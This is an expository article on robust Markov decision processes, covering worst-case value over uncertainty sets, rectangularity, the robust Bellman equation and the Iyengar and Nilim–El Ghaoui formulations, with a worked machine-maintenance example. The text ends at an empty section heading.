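# Robust Markov decision processes: worst-case value over uncertainty sets, compared with preserving the ranking of policies

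## What is a Markov decision process, and what goes wrong when its probabilities are wrong?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step someone picks an action, collects a reward, and moves to a new situation that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The model originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now also used in economics, ecology, healthcare, telecommunications, and reinforcement learning, the study of how to find good behaviour from trial and reward. Solving an MDP requires the probabilities of these moves, and in most applications nobody knows them exactly. One response is a robust MDP, which replaces the single estimate with a set of possible probabilities. Solving it means finding the plan that does best if the least favourable member of the set is true.

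### The parts of the model

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the simplest version, with finitely many states and actions and discrete time steps. A state s is a situation that calls for a choice, and an action a is one of the options available there. The reward r(s, a) is the amount earned by taking a in s. The transition model P, also called a kernel, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. For each pair (s, a), these probabilities add up to one. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that they depend only on the current state and action, however the process reached that state.

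In a small example, a machine is either working or broken. While it works, its owner can run it hot or cool. Running it hot earns 1 and leaves it working with probability p; otherwise it breaks for good and earns 0 from then on. Running it cool earns 0.4 and never breaks it. The only uncertain transition probability is p.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The most general policies are history-dependent, meaning they can use every past state and action ("run cool after two hot steps in a row"). A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It may still randomise, choosing action a in state s with probability π(a | s). A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and the machine has two of these, "always hot" and "always cool". Stationary deterministic policies are the easiest to store and carry out. Grand-Clément points out that randomised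 policies can also be hard to justify to the people who must follow them, for instance when the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments.

To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the value, the expected discounted sum:

V(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the value used for the machine throughout, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 10, is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The quantity 1 − γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process stops after any given step.

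Write v(s) for the value when the process starts in state s. For a stationary policy, v satisfies a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A broken machine has value 0, so the value of a machine that always runs hot satisfies v = 1 + 0.9 × p × v, which gives v = 1/(1 − 0.9p). For a machine that always runs cool, v = 0.4 + 0.9v, which gives v = 4 for any p.

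| p | Value of always hot | Value of always cool | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4 | hot |
| 0.85 | 4.26 | 4 | hot |
| 5/6 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 4 | cool |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 4 | cool |

Suppose the owner's best estimate is p = 0.9. Under the nominal model, which treats this estimate as exact, running hot is the best policy and has a value of 5.26. If p is really 0.85, that value is about a quarter too high, but running hot is still best. If p is really 0.8, running hot is no longer best, and the owner gets 3.57 instead of the 4 that was available.

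### Finding the best policy

Comparing all policies one by one is hopeless in larger problems, because the number of stationary deterministic policies alone grows exponentially with the number of states. A second Bellman equation avoids the enumeration by putting a maximum over actions where the policy used to be:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

This equation has exactly one solution. Applying its right-hand side to two different guesses at v multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the same solution from any starting guess. Value iteration, the simplest solution method, consists of this repeated application.

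The solution v is the best value any policy can achieve, and a stationary deterministic policy achieves it from every starting state at once, a result Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". Taking a maximising action in each state gives such a policy. Memory brings no advantage. A policy that uses the full history for one step and collects v afterwards cannot beat the best single action in that step, because the reward and the next-state probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of steps, and discounting makes whatever remains negligible. More than one policy can be optimal. For example, at p = 5/6 the owner does equally well by running hot, running cool or tossing a coin.

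The equation can be checked by hand at p = 0.9. Running hot gives 1 + 0.81 × 5.26 = 5.26, while one cool step followed by a return to hot gives 0.4 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.14, so hot is better. At p = 0.8 the best choice depends on how many steps remain. If value iteration starts from v = 0, which assigns no value to anything after the last step, the k-th round gives the best choice with k steps to go. Hot is best with nine or fewer steps remaining, and cool is best with ten or more. A survival rate of 0.8 is therefore too low to justify running hot only if the owner plans at least ten steps ahead.

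### How a small error grows

All of this assumes that P is known. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) helped give robust MDPs their standard form. In it, Iyengar observes that practitioners estimate P from historical data and then compute the optimal policy as if the estimate were exact. He warns that the optimal policy is "quite sensitive" to estimation errors and that ignoring them can seriously degrade performance.

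In a one-off bet that pays 1 with probability p, an error of 0.1 in p changes the expected payoff by 0.1. In the machine example, changing p from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the value of running hot from 5.26 to 3.57, because the error compounds with each step. The chance that the machine still works after ten hot steps is p¹⁰, which falls from 35% to 11%.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a standard identity that explains the gap of 1.69. The gap between a policy's true and modelled values is a discounted sum of one-step prediction errors along the path that the true process follows. When the true p is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9, the estimate adds 0.1 at each hot step to the chance of reaching a state with a modelled value of 5.26. After discounting, the error at each step is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.26 = 0.474. The real machine runs for a discounted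 total of 3.57 steps, and 0.474 × 3.57 = 1.69. The gap therefore depends on both the number of steps at which the error recurs and the future value at stake in each of them.

This double role is behind the square in the simulation lemma, a bound that Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest error in the modelled rewards, and let d be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute differences over next states. Then the true and modelled values of any policy differ by at most

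e/(1 − γ) + γd / (2(1 − γ)²)

The value lost to a reward error grows in proportion to the effective horizon, while the value lost to a transition error grows with the square of the horizon. This is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats transition errors as the more serious of the two. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and a machine that survives each hot step with probability 0.99 has a value of 50.3. Lowering that probability to 0.98 reduces the value by a third, to 33.6.

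For larger errors the lemma exaggerates. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the looseness to its proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track instead how much of the two state distributions still overlaps after t steps, and show that the overlap is at least (1 − d/2)ᵗ. With correct rewards, their bound on the value error is

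1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2))

and no smaller bound holds in general. Their proof of that last point is, in effect, the machine run hot. In one model a state that pays 1 lasts for ever, and in the other it gives way to a worthless state with probability d/2 at each step. For p = 1 against p = 0.9, d is 0.2 and the values are 10 and 5.26, a gap of 4.74 that meets the new bound exactly. The old lemma allows a gap of 9 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10. Lobel and Parr also explain what the extra risk does: it acts like a lower discount factor, γp in place of γ, because breaking down and running out of time have the same effect on future rewards.

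*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites this result to show that the lemma's dependence on the horizon is "structurally tight". That seems right only for small errors, where the old bound is the best possible linear approximation to the new one. Once d exceeds 1 − γ, the old bound is far too large.

Both bounds describe the worst arrangement of errors, and the errors in real data can do less harm. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, used the records of a mail-order clothing business, with 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Their states were 64 types of customer, sorted by how recently and how often they had bought and how much they had spent, and the actions were to mail a catalogue or not. They treated the full records as the truth, split them into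 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations, and estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from each.

The errors in the transition probabilities averaged only 0.0006 over the transitions that can occur. Yet the estimated value per customer ranged from $26.59 to $30.49 across the middle 95% of subsamples, when the true value was $28.54. Errors in the estimated rewards account for some of that spread. An earlier version of the work, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), found that the standard deviation fell only from 6.4% of the value with 0.66 million transitions to 2.9% with 16 million.

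In the 2007 article's catalogue data, the standard deviation rose only modestly as the horizon lengthened. It stayed between 3.3% and 3.6% of the value for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.98, and reached 5.3% only at 0.996, an effective horizon of 250. This is plausibly because errors in 64 states point in different directions and partly cancel, whereas the worst-case bounds assume they all point the same way. The machine has only one uncertain number, so there are no other errors to offset a mistake in it.

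### What optimisation does to the errors

So far the policy has been fixed in advance. Using the same faulty model to choose the policy makes the problem worse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even when every estimate is right on average. The underlying inequality, from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is E[max X] ≥ max E[X], which means the average of the largest of several noisy scores is at least as large as the largest of their averages.

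Suppose the machine's true p is 0.8, and the owner's data yield an estimate of 0.9 or 0.7 with equal chance, so the estimate is correct on average. When the estimate is 0.9, the owner runs hot, expects 5.26 and gets 3.57. When it is 0.7, the owner runs cool, expects 4 and gets 4. On average the owner expects 4.63 and gets 3.79, but would have got 4 by running cool every time. The two errors in p are equal in size, but their effects do not cancel because the owner runs hot only when the estimate is too high.

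Some of the overestimate would occur even without choosing between policies. The value of running hot is a curved function of p, so its average over the two estimates is 3.98, compared with a true value of 3.57. Mannor and colleagues show that value is generally linear in the rewards but strongly nonlinear in the transition probabilities, so unbiased estimates of the probabilities still give biased values. This effect was negligible in their data. The 250 estimates for the firm's existing policy averaged $28.65, which was eleven cents too high, and the difference was not statistically significant.

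The bias from choosing a policy was substantial. The same study computed an optimal policy from 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and then valued it again on the held-back data. The first estimate exceeded the second by an average of 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59, or about $2.10 per customer. Replacing the old policy with the true optimum would have gained only about $5, so a manager who used the first estimate as a forecast would have considerably overestimated the benefit of the change. With 20% of the data, the overestimate fell to between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on the discount factor.

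In a sequential problem, this bias can arise in every state, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum in each one. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one action ends the process with a reward of 0 and the other leads to a state with many further actions, each with a very noisy reward that averages −0.1. The second action is worse on average, but a learner with few samples may choose it, because one of the many further actions is bound to look good and the equation uses its inflated estimate to value the earlier choice.

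Mannor and colleagues valued the chosen policy on fresh data, which corrects the forecast of its value but does not produce the policy that better data would have found. They doubt that any general procedure can produce that policy. Lobel and Parr show that the value lost by optimising in the wrong model is at most the error in valuing the truly best policy plus the error in valuing the chosen one. For a true p of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.9, the first error is zero and the second is 1.69, so the bound is 1.69, while the actual loss is 0.43. But computing either error requires the true p, which the owner doesn't know.

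Someone who has to act on an uncertain model can ask how much value a policy guarantees, whichever plausible probabilities are true. They can also ask whether the model ranks policies correctly, however wrong its estimates of their values are.

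## How did Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui state the problem?

A robust MDP addresses the question about guaranteed value. Write U for its uncertainty set, the transition models that the decision maker treats as possible. The worst-case value of a policy π is its lowest value over U, and the robust problem is to make that value as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

Suppose the machine's owner estimates p at 0.85 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. Running hot is better if p is 0.85, but if p is 0.8 it earns only 3.57, compared with 4 for running cool. The robust policy is therefore to run cool. But a robust policy is not always the more cautious one. If p could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95, running hot would earn at least 4.26, so the robust policy would be to run hot.

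The formula can be read as a game with two moves. The decision maker commits to a policy, and then an imagined opponent, usually called nature, sees the policy and picks the member of U that gives it the lowest value. The thesis *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* describes this worst-case problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, provided that U has the independence property discussed below. Nature's move is a way of finding the policy's lowest value over U, and doesn't assume that the world is hostile. Because nature moves after seeing the policy, the policy is guaranteed at least that value whichever member of U is true.

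### Iyengar's version

For each state-action pair (s, a), Iyengar takes a set 𝒫(s, a) of probability distributions over the next state, and he builds the uncertainty set from these sets. In the machine example, the set for running hot contains every distribution that keeps the machine working with probability p and breaks it with probability 1 − p, for p from 0.8 to 0.9. The set for running cool contains a single distribution, because its probabilities are known. Iyengar calls his model an ambiguous Markov decision process, following a convention from decision analysis in which "uncertainty" means randomness with known probabilities and "ambiguity" means that the probabilities themselves are unknown.

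He then attaches a set of measures to each policy. Each measure assigns a probability to every possible history of states and actions. In an ordinary MDP, a policy and a starting state determine exactly one measure. In Iyengar's model they determine many, one for each way of picking a distribution from the relevant set at every point the process might reach. He assumes that nature's pick at one point does not restrict its picks at others. This is the independence property mentioned above, which Iyengar calls rectangularity. In two hot steps, for example, nature may use p = 0.8 both times, or 0.8 and then 0.9.

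Write T(π) for the set of measures attached to π. Iyengar defines the value of the policy from a starting state s as

V(π)(s) = inf over P in T(π) of E_P[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

and the robust value of the state as the supremum of this quantity over all policies, including those that randomise or use the whole history. The infimum ("inf") is the greatest lower bound. It replaces the minimum because a set need not have a least favourable member. If p could be any number above 0.8 but not 0.8 itself, the value of running hot could come as close as one likes to 3.57 without reaching it. The supremum does the same job for policies, which matters because Iyengar allows infinitely many states and actions, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. His rewards may also depend on the next state, in which case nature's choice affects the immediate reward as well as the future.

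Replacing the infimum with a supremum gives what Iyengar calls the optimistic value of a policy, its highest possible value under any measure in T(π). The policy's value under any particular measure in the set lies between its robust and optimistic values. These are 3.57 and 5.26 for running hot, and both are 4 for running cool. Maximising the robust and optimistic values over policies also gives lower and upper bounds on the best value achievable if the true model were known. For p from 0.8 to 0.9, that value is between 4 and 5.26. Iyengar notes that all his results for the robust value have counterparts for the optimistic value.

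The two criteria can recommend opposite policies. An owner who maximises the optimistic value runs the machine hot and may get only 3.57. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the owner favours the uncertain option deliberately. Optimism makes more sense for someone who can experiment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning algorithms, E³ and R-Max, that use optimism to steer exploration towards the parts of a problem the learner knows least about.

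### Nilim and El Ghaoui's version

Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, of the University of California, Berkeley, approached the problem from control theory. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), they minimise the highest expected cost, whereas Iyengar maximises the lowest expected reward. These two problems are the same apart from a change of sign, but the papers also differ in scope and vocabulary.

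| | Iyengar | Nilim and El Ghaoui |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | finite or countably infinite | finite |
| Policies considered | any, including randomised and history-dependent | deterministic, based on the current state and time |
| Name of the opponent | adversary | nature |
| Opponent chooses probabilities once and for all | static model | stationary uncertainty |
| Opponent may choose again at every step | dynamic model | time-varying uncertainty |

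For each action, Nilim and El Ghaoui use a set of transition matrices, each with one row of next-state probabilities per state. They require only that each row be a probability distribution, so the sets need not be convex, meaning they need not contain the averages of their members. An owner with two conflicting estimates of p for the machine, 0.8 and 0.9, can use a set with just those two values.

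If the true probabilities never change, past data can show which values are plausible, so stationary uncertainty is easier to justify statistically. But the resulting game over a finite number of steps "seems to be hard to solve". The time-varying game can be solved by dynamic programming, but a plausible set is difficult to specify when the probabilities may change at any moment. Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui compromise by deriving the sets as if the probabilities were fixed and then solving the time-varying game. Nature has more options in that game, so the computed worst case is at least as bad as the one under fixed probabilities.

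Their central result concerns the order of play. In terms of rewards, it reads

max over π of min over P of V(π, P) = min over P of max over π of V(π, P)

On the left the decision maker moves first, and on the right nature does. The left side never exceeds the right in any game, because moving second is never a disadvantage. For any policy π and model P, the lowest value of π is at most V(π, P), which is at most the highest value available under P. Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that the two sides are equal, which they call "perfect duality". They add that the value stays the same if the players alternate, each choosing one step at a time.

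The machine example shows the equality, since the owner's worst-case value is 4 whoever moves first. If the owner moves first, running cool guarantees 4. If nature moves first and sets p above 5/6, the owner runs hot and gets more than 4. If nature sets p at 5/6 or lower, the owner can run cool and get exactly 4.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how the equality can fail. A decision maker chooses once between two actions. One yields a prize of 1 with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the decision maker has to choose first, nature sets p so that the chosen action fails, and the prize is 0. If nature has to choose first, its best choice is p = 1/2, and the expected prize is 1/2. The gap exists because both actions depend on the same unknown number. Nilim and El Ghaoui exclude this case by giving each action its own set, from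 which nature chooses separately. Nature could then make both actions fail, and the result would be 0 in either order. The gap would also close if the decision maker could choose by tossing a coin, since the expected prize would then be 1/2 in either order.

When nature has a worst choice P*, duality implies that the robust policy is also an ordinary optimal policy for P*. In the machine example, P* is p = 0.8, and running cool is the best policy for a machine known to survive each hot step with that probability. Robust planning is thus equivalent to planning with one suitably pessimistic model, but that model is not known in advance because it depends on which future states are valuable.

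Iyengar's preprint is misleading on one point. He proves that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against a static adversary as against a dynamic one. He then remarks that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary, and that the optimal ones are "universal" policies, a term from Thomas Cover's work on investment portfolios. By the same reasoning as before, a policy with memory cannot guarantee more than the robust value, even if it learns the fixed probabilities, because nature can fix P* for good and memory brings no advantage in a fixed MDP. Memory can bring higher earnings when the true model is milder than P*, and Iyengar's remark seems right only in that sense.

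Nilim and El Ghaoui reach a matching conclusion for their narrower class of policies. With discounting and an infinite horizon, stationary and time-varying uncertainty give the same optimal value, so their compromise does not change that value. Over a finite number of steps, the two values can differ because the worst-case probabilities near the end may differ from the earlier ones. With discounting, the gap between the values shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows.

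### Earlier work

Worst-case planning under unknown probabilities is older than either paper. In *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, Shapiro traces it in stochastic programming, a neighbouring branch of optimisation, at least as far back as Žáčková's work. Work on MDPs began with J. K. Satia's 1968 thesis at Stanford and an article he published with R. L. Lave in 1973. According to Iyengar, Satia and Lave confined the transition matrix to a polytope, a region with flat faces, such as the one formed by upper and lower limits on each probability. They wrote the worst-case version of the Bellman equation for finite problems, but did not explicitly prove that its solution was the robust value.

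Satia and Lave also proposed a method for finding the worst-case value of a given policy. The method fixes a distribution for each state, solves for the values, uses those values to find the worst distributions, and repeats until nothing changes. Iyengar points out that they did not show that it converges. C. C. White and H. K. Eldeib again used polytopes in 1994. Iyengar objects that this whole line of work did not explain how to construct the polytope, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one.

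*Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), the journal version of work that Givan, Leach and Dean presented in 1997, uses a simpler model of uncertainty, with an upper and a lower bound on each transition probability and each reward. The resulting problems can be solved efficiently. Nilim and El Ghaoui object that such intervals can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. The objection is fair for probabilities estimated from data, because separate intervals allow combinations of extreme values that the data make very unlikely.

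Bagnell, Ng and Schneider state the game explicitly in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001). They showed that finding the best policy against the worst model is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, but that the problem is tractable for convex uncertainty sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui credit them with giving the recursion for the infinite-horizon problem, though without a proof or a specific algorithm. Besides correcting for scarce data, Bagnell and his colleagues wanted to plan in processes that are only nearly Markovian, where the next state depends on more than the current one, and to bound the error from dividing continuous sensor readings into a finite number of states.

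Iyengar took his theory mainly from economics. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had studied people who plan over several periods and hold a set of prior probabilities instead of the single one in standard theory. They extended earlier work by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who had given axioms for ranking options by their lowest expected utility. With a set of priors, a plan that looks best today may no longer look best tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Shapiro explains that Epstein and Schneider introduced rectangularity to prevent such reversals. Iyengar saw that the same condition makes dynamic programming work for robust MDPs. The economists had concentrated on justifying the use of several priors, and he notes that they did not say how to choose the set or try to solve the resulting problems efficiently.

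### The dispute over the Berkeley report

Iyengar submitted his paper in December 2002 and revised it in May 2004. While preparing it for publication, he learned of a 2002 technical report in which Nilim and El Ghaoui had formulated the finite-horizon problem in the context of aircraft routing. He gives them priority for uncertainty sets based on statistical confidence regions, but concedes much less on the theory. Although he obtained his own results on computing with such sets independently, he says they "are not new".

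One of his objections is that their recursion agrees with his only if the sets are convex, which he calls a very restrictive assumption. The 2003 conference paper drops that assumption, and the abstract of the journal article, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), refers to "possibly nonconvex sets". The restriction had little effect on the recursion because an expected value is linear in the probabilities, so adding averages of a set's members to the set never reduces the lowest expected value.

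Iyengar's more serious criticism is that the 2002 report did not prove that any policy achieves the value its recursion computes. The conference paper has a theorem stating that the recursion solves the time-varying game and gives an optimal policy, and it refers readers to a longer Berkeley report of January 2004 for the proof. Iyengar's revision of May 2004 still discusses only the 2002 report, so his criticism does not apply to the later statement of the result.

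He also complains that Nilim and El Ghaoui do not recognise the importance of rectangularity, without which the recursion may compute something other than the worst-case value. This objection is still partly valid for the conference paper. Its definition lets nature choose separately for each action and time step, but does not say that nature may choose separately for each state. The recursion nevertheless takes the worst row for each state separately.

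The difference matters in one of their examples, where a single limit on statistical plausibility applies to the whole transition matrix. Under that limit, an implausible row for one state restricts how implausible the other rows can be, but the recursion lets each row be as implausible as the entire limit allows. The computed value is still a valid guarantee, but it is the worst case over a larger set than the original, so it may be needlessly pessimistic.

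Nilim and El Ghaoui's 2005 abstract presents the dynamic-programming solution as a consequence of perfect duality and does not mention rectangularity. Shapiro later wrote that they used the property "in an implicit form". That seems fair to both sides, because Nilim and El Ghaoui had a working method and a theorem, while Iyengar identified the assumption on which both depend. But Iyengar goes too far in saying that the recursion gives the robust value if and only if his condition holds. Shapiro argues that Iyengar's construction is only one way to obtain the necessary decomposition, and he gives examples of sets that have the property for some objective functions but not others.

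Nilim and El Ghaoui, like Iyengar, aimed to address statistical error, which they described as a factor limiting the use of MDPs in real problems. Their 2005 article works through a path-planning example and measures the benefit of robustness in expected travel time. Neither they nor Iyengar presented worst-case value as a standard of safety. That description comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which concerns the learned models that AI systems use for planning and classifies robust MDPs as "a cardinal safety criterion". "Cardinal" here means that the criterion is based on amounts of value, whereas the paper's proposed alternative depends only on which of two policies is better.

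## Why can the worst case be found one state at a time?

The worst case can be found one state at a time because the transition distribution for each state-action pair can be chosen independently of the others. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 state-action pairs. If each pair has two candidate distributions, the uncertainty set contains 2²⁰ transition models, more than a million. Robust dynamic programming computes only 40 expected values per round, one for each candidate, and still converges to a policy's exact worst-case value over all these models.

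### The independence condition

An uncertainty set U is sa-rectangular if it contains every transition model that one can assemble by taking a distribution from 𝒫(s, a) for each pair (s, a), and no other models:

U = { P : P(· | s, a) ∈ 𝒫(s, a) for every s and a }

U is the Cartesian product of the sets 𝒫(s, a). One test is to take two models in U and swap their distributions for one state-action pair. Both resulting models must still belong to U.

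The machine passes this test trivially, because only one of its state-action pairs is uncertain. Suppose running it cool could also break it, with a survival probability q between 0.95 and 1, while the survival probability p for running it hot lies between 0.8 and 0.95. If every p can occur with every q, the set is sa-rectangular. Plotted with p and q as axes, the set is a filled rectangle, which explains the name. But if both probabilities depended on the quality of one batch of lubricant, a low p would always come with a low q. The possible combinations of p and q would then form a sloping line inside the rectangle, and the set would fail the test.

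Iyengar's version of the condition also requires the set of measures for a whole policy to be the product of the sets for its individual time steps.

### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar first considers a process that lasts N steps and then pays a final reward that depends only on the last state. Suppose it has reached step n after some history h of states and actions. The rest of a policy splits into a rule for the present step and a continuation for the later ones. Nature's choice splits in the same way, into distributions p for the present step and P̄ for everything after it. From here on, the worst-case value of the policy is

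inf over (p, P̄) of E_p[ r + γ E_P̄[ later rewards ] ]

where r is the present reward. P̄ has no effect on r, so nature uses it only to make the later rewards as low as possible. The proof therefore moves part of the infimum inside the expectation:

inf over p of E_p[ r + γ · inf over P̄ of E_P̄[ later rewards ] ]

This line fails without rectangularity. In the second expression, nature can pick a different worst continuation for each possible next state, whatever p it used to get there. This extra freedom can only help nature, so the second expression never exceeds the first. For the two to be equal, p and the separate worst continuations must together form a single choice that nature could have made at the outset. Rectangularity guarantees this. If a state has no worst continuation, nature can use one that comes within ε of the infimum, for any ε > 0.

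Iyengar shows how the line can fail with an example from Epstein and Schneider. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, announces at the next step whether it is green, and reveals its exact colour one step later. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red has an expected payoff of 1/3 for every possible mixture, but the second expression gives 1/9. Once the player knows that the ball is not green, the least favourable urn has 60 blue balls, and the chance of red is 1/3. Before the announcement, the least favourable urn has 60 green balls, and the chance of "not green" is also 1/3. The second expression multiplies these two chances, although no urn can have both 60 blue and 60 green balls. The result is still a valid lower bound on the expected payoff, but it is far too pessimistic.

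When the line holds, the inner infimum is the continuation's worst-case value. Let Vₙ(h) be the highest worst-case value that any policy can secure from step n onwards after history h. No continuation can secure more than Vₙ₊₁, and for any ε > 0, a single continuation comes within ε of it after every history, because the decision maker can plan separately for each history. So Vₙ₊₁ can replace the later rewards. Grand-Clément points out that the set of policies is also a Cartesian product. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on the decision maker's freedom to plan separately, and rectangularity gives nature the same freedom.

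The present rule may still pick its action at random. If it picks action a with probability q(a), nature minimises the expected value for each action separately, and the result is the average Σₐ q(a) m(a), where

m(a) = inf over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vₙ₊₁ ]

An average never exceeds its largest term, so the decision maker can do just as well by always taking the action with the highest m(a). This step requires the actions available in the same state to be independent. If they share an unknown number, randomising can help, as the coin did in the single-prize example.

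What remains is to show that the history doesn't matter, and Iyengar does this by working backwards from the end. The final reward depends only on the last state. If Vₙ₊₁ depends only on the state at step n + 1, then every term in m(a) depends only on the present state, the action and the next state, and so Vₙ depends only on the state at step n. The result is the robust Bellman equation:

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ inf over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Vₙ₊₁(s′) ]

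The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in the infimum. Taking a maximising action in each state at each step gives an optimal policy that is deterministic and Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and the time.

Nilim and El Ghaoui derive the same recursion from duality, meaning that the optimal worst-case value is the same whether nature or the decision maker chooses first. Grand-Clément explains why this duality holds even for nonconvex uncertainty sets. Given the values of the next states, the worst distribution for a pair (s, a) is the same whether or not the policy takes action a in state s. Nature therefore does just as well by choosing first. But the worst distribution does depend on the values of the next states, so a single model may not be worst for every policy.

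### Planning without a last step

With an infinite horizon there is no final reward from which to work backwards. If the rewards and the sets 𝒫(s, a) stay the same at every step, however, the time index can go, and the equation becomes a condition on a single function v:

v(s) = maxₐ inf over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The robust operator L takes a guess at v and returns the right-hand side evaluated at that guess. A solution is a guess that L leaves unchanged.

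Like the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation, L is a γ-contraction, meaning that applying it to two guesses multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ. Taking the infimum preserves this property, because if two functions of p never differ by more than some amount, neither do their infima. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, L therefore has exactly one fixed point, and applying L repeatedly converges to it.

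Iyengar then shows that this fixed point is the robust value. For any policy, replacing the maximising action with the policy's own action cannot raise the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation. Doing this for n steps produces nested infima, which rectangularity turns into a single infimum over the policy's measures. The remaining steps contribute at most an amount proportional to γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so no policy has a worst-case value above v. Conversely, a stationary policy that takes an action within ε of the best in each state loses at most ε per step, or ε/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. With finitely many actions, ε can be zero.

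The contraction argument itself never uses rectangularity, as Grand-Clément notes, so convergence is no evidence that the independence condition holds.

Robust value iteration applies L repeatedly. After k rounds, the error in every state is at most γᵏ times the largest initial error, the same rate as without uncertainty. Iyengar checked this on random problems with 500 states, ten actions and a discount factor of 0.9, stopping when successive rounds differed by less than a millionth. The ordinary method needed 153 to 154 rounds on average and the robust one 151 to 153. Raising the confidence level of the uncertainty sets from 5% to 95%, which makes them larger, did not increase the number of rounds. Each robust round takes more computation because it includes a minimisation for every state-action pair.

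### The machine solved

Let p lie anywhere from 0.8 to 0.95. A broken machine is worth 0 and a working one is worth more, so nature always picks p = 0.8 when the owner runs hot. If v is the current guess at the value of a working machine, hot gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × v = 1 + 0.72v and cool gives 0.4 + 0.9v. The robust Bellman equation is

v = max( 1 + 0.72v, 0.4 + 0.9v )

The two options are equal at v = 3.33. Hot is better below that value, and cool is better above it. Starting from zero, the rounds go as follows.

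| Round | Hot | Cool | New value of v | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | hot |
| 2 | 1.72 | 1.30 | 1.72 | hot |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.95 | 2.24 | hot |
| 4 | 2.61 | 2.41 | 2.61 | hot |
| 8 | 3.31 | 3.29 | 3.31 | hot |
| 9 | 3.39 | 3.38 | 3.39 | hot |
| 10 | 3.44 | 3.45 | 3.45 | cool |
| 11 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.50 | cool |
| Limit | 3.88 | 4 | 4 | cool |

The value passes 3.33 in the ninth round, and from the tenth round on the chosen action is to run cool. The remaining distance to 4 then shrinks by a tenth each round. The robust policy is to run cool for ever, which guarantees a value of 4, compared with 3.57 for running hot for ever. Running hot for even one step before running cool lowers the guarantee to 3.88, as the last row shows.

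The top of the interval does not affect this result. Running hot would be worth 6.90 at p = 0.95, but the robust value would be the same if the interval ended at 0.9 or 0.8.

The policy settles long before the value does. At round 10 the owner already has the right policy, but the computed value is still 0.55 too low. In a larger problem nobody knows the limit in advance, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. Nilim and El Ghaoui stop when two successive rounds differ by less than (1 − γ)ε/2γ in every state, which guarantees a policy within ε of the best. For ε = 0.01, the machine's owner would stop after 55 rounds.

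Nature's choice is unusually simple here because the ranking of the two next states never changes. Suppose instead that the owner can sell a broken machine for 5 in the step after it breaks. In the early rounds, the computed value of a working machine is below 5, so survival is the worse outcome for the owner and nature picks p = 0.95. Once that value passes 5, a breakdown is worse and nature switches to p = 0.8. The minimisation therefore has to be repeated in every round with the latest values.

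### Improving a policy instead of a value

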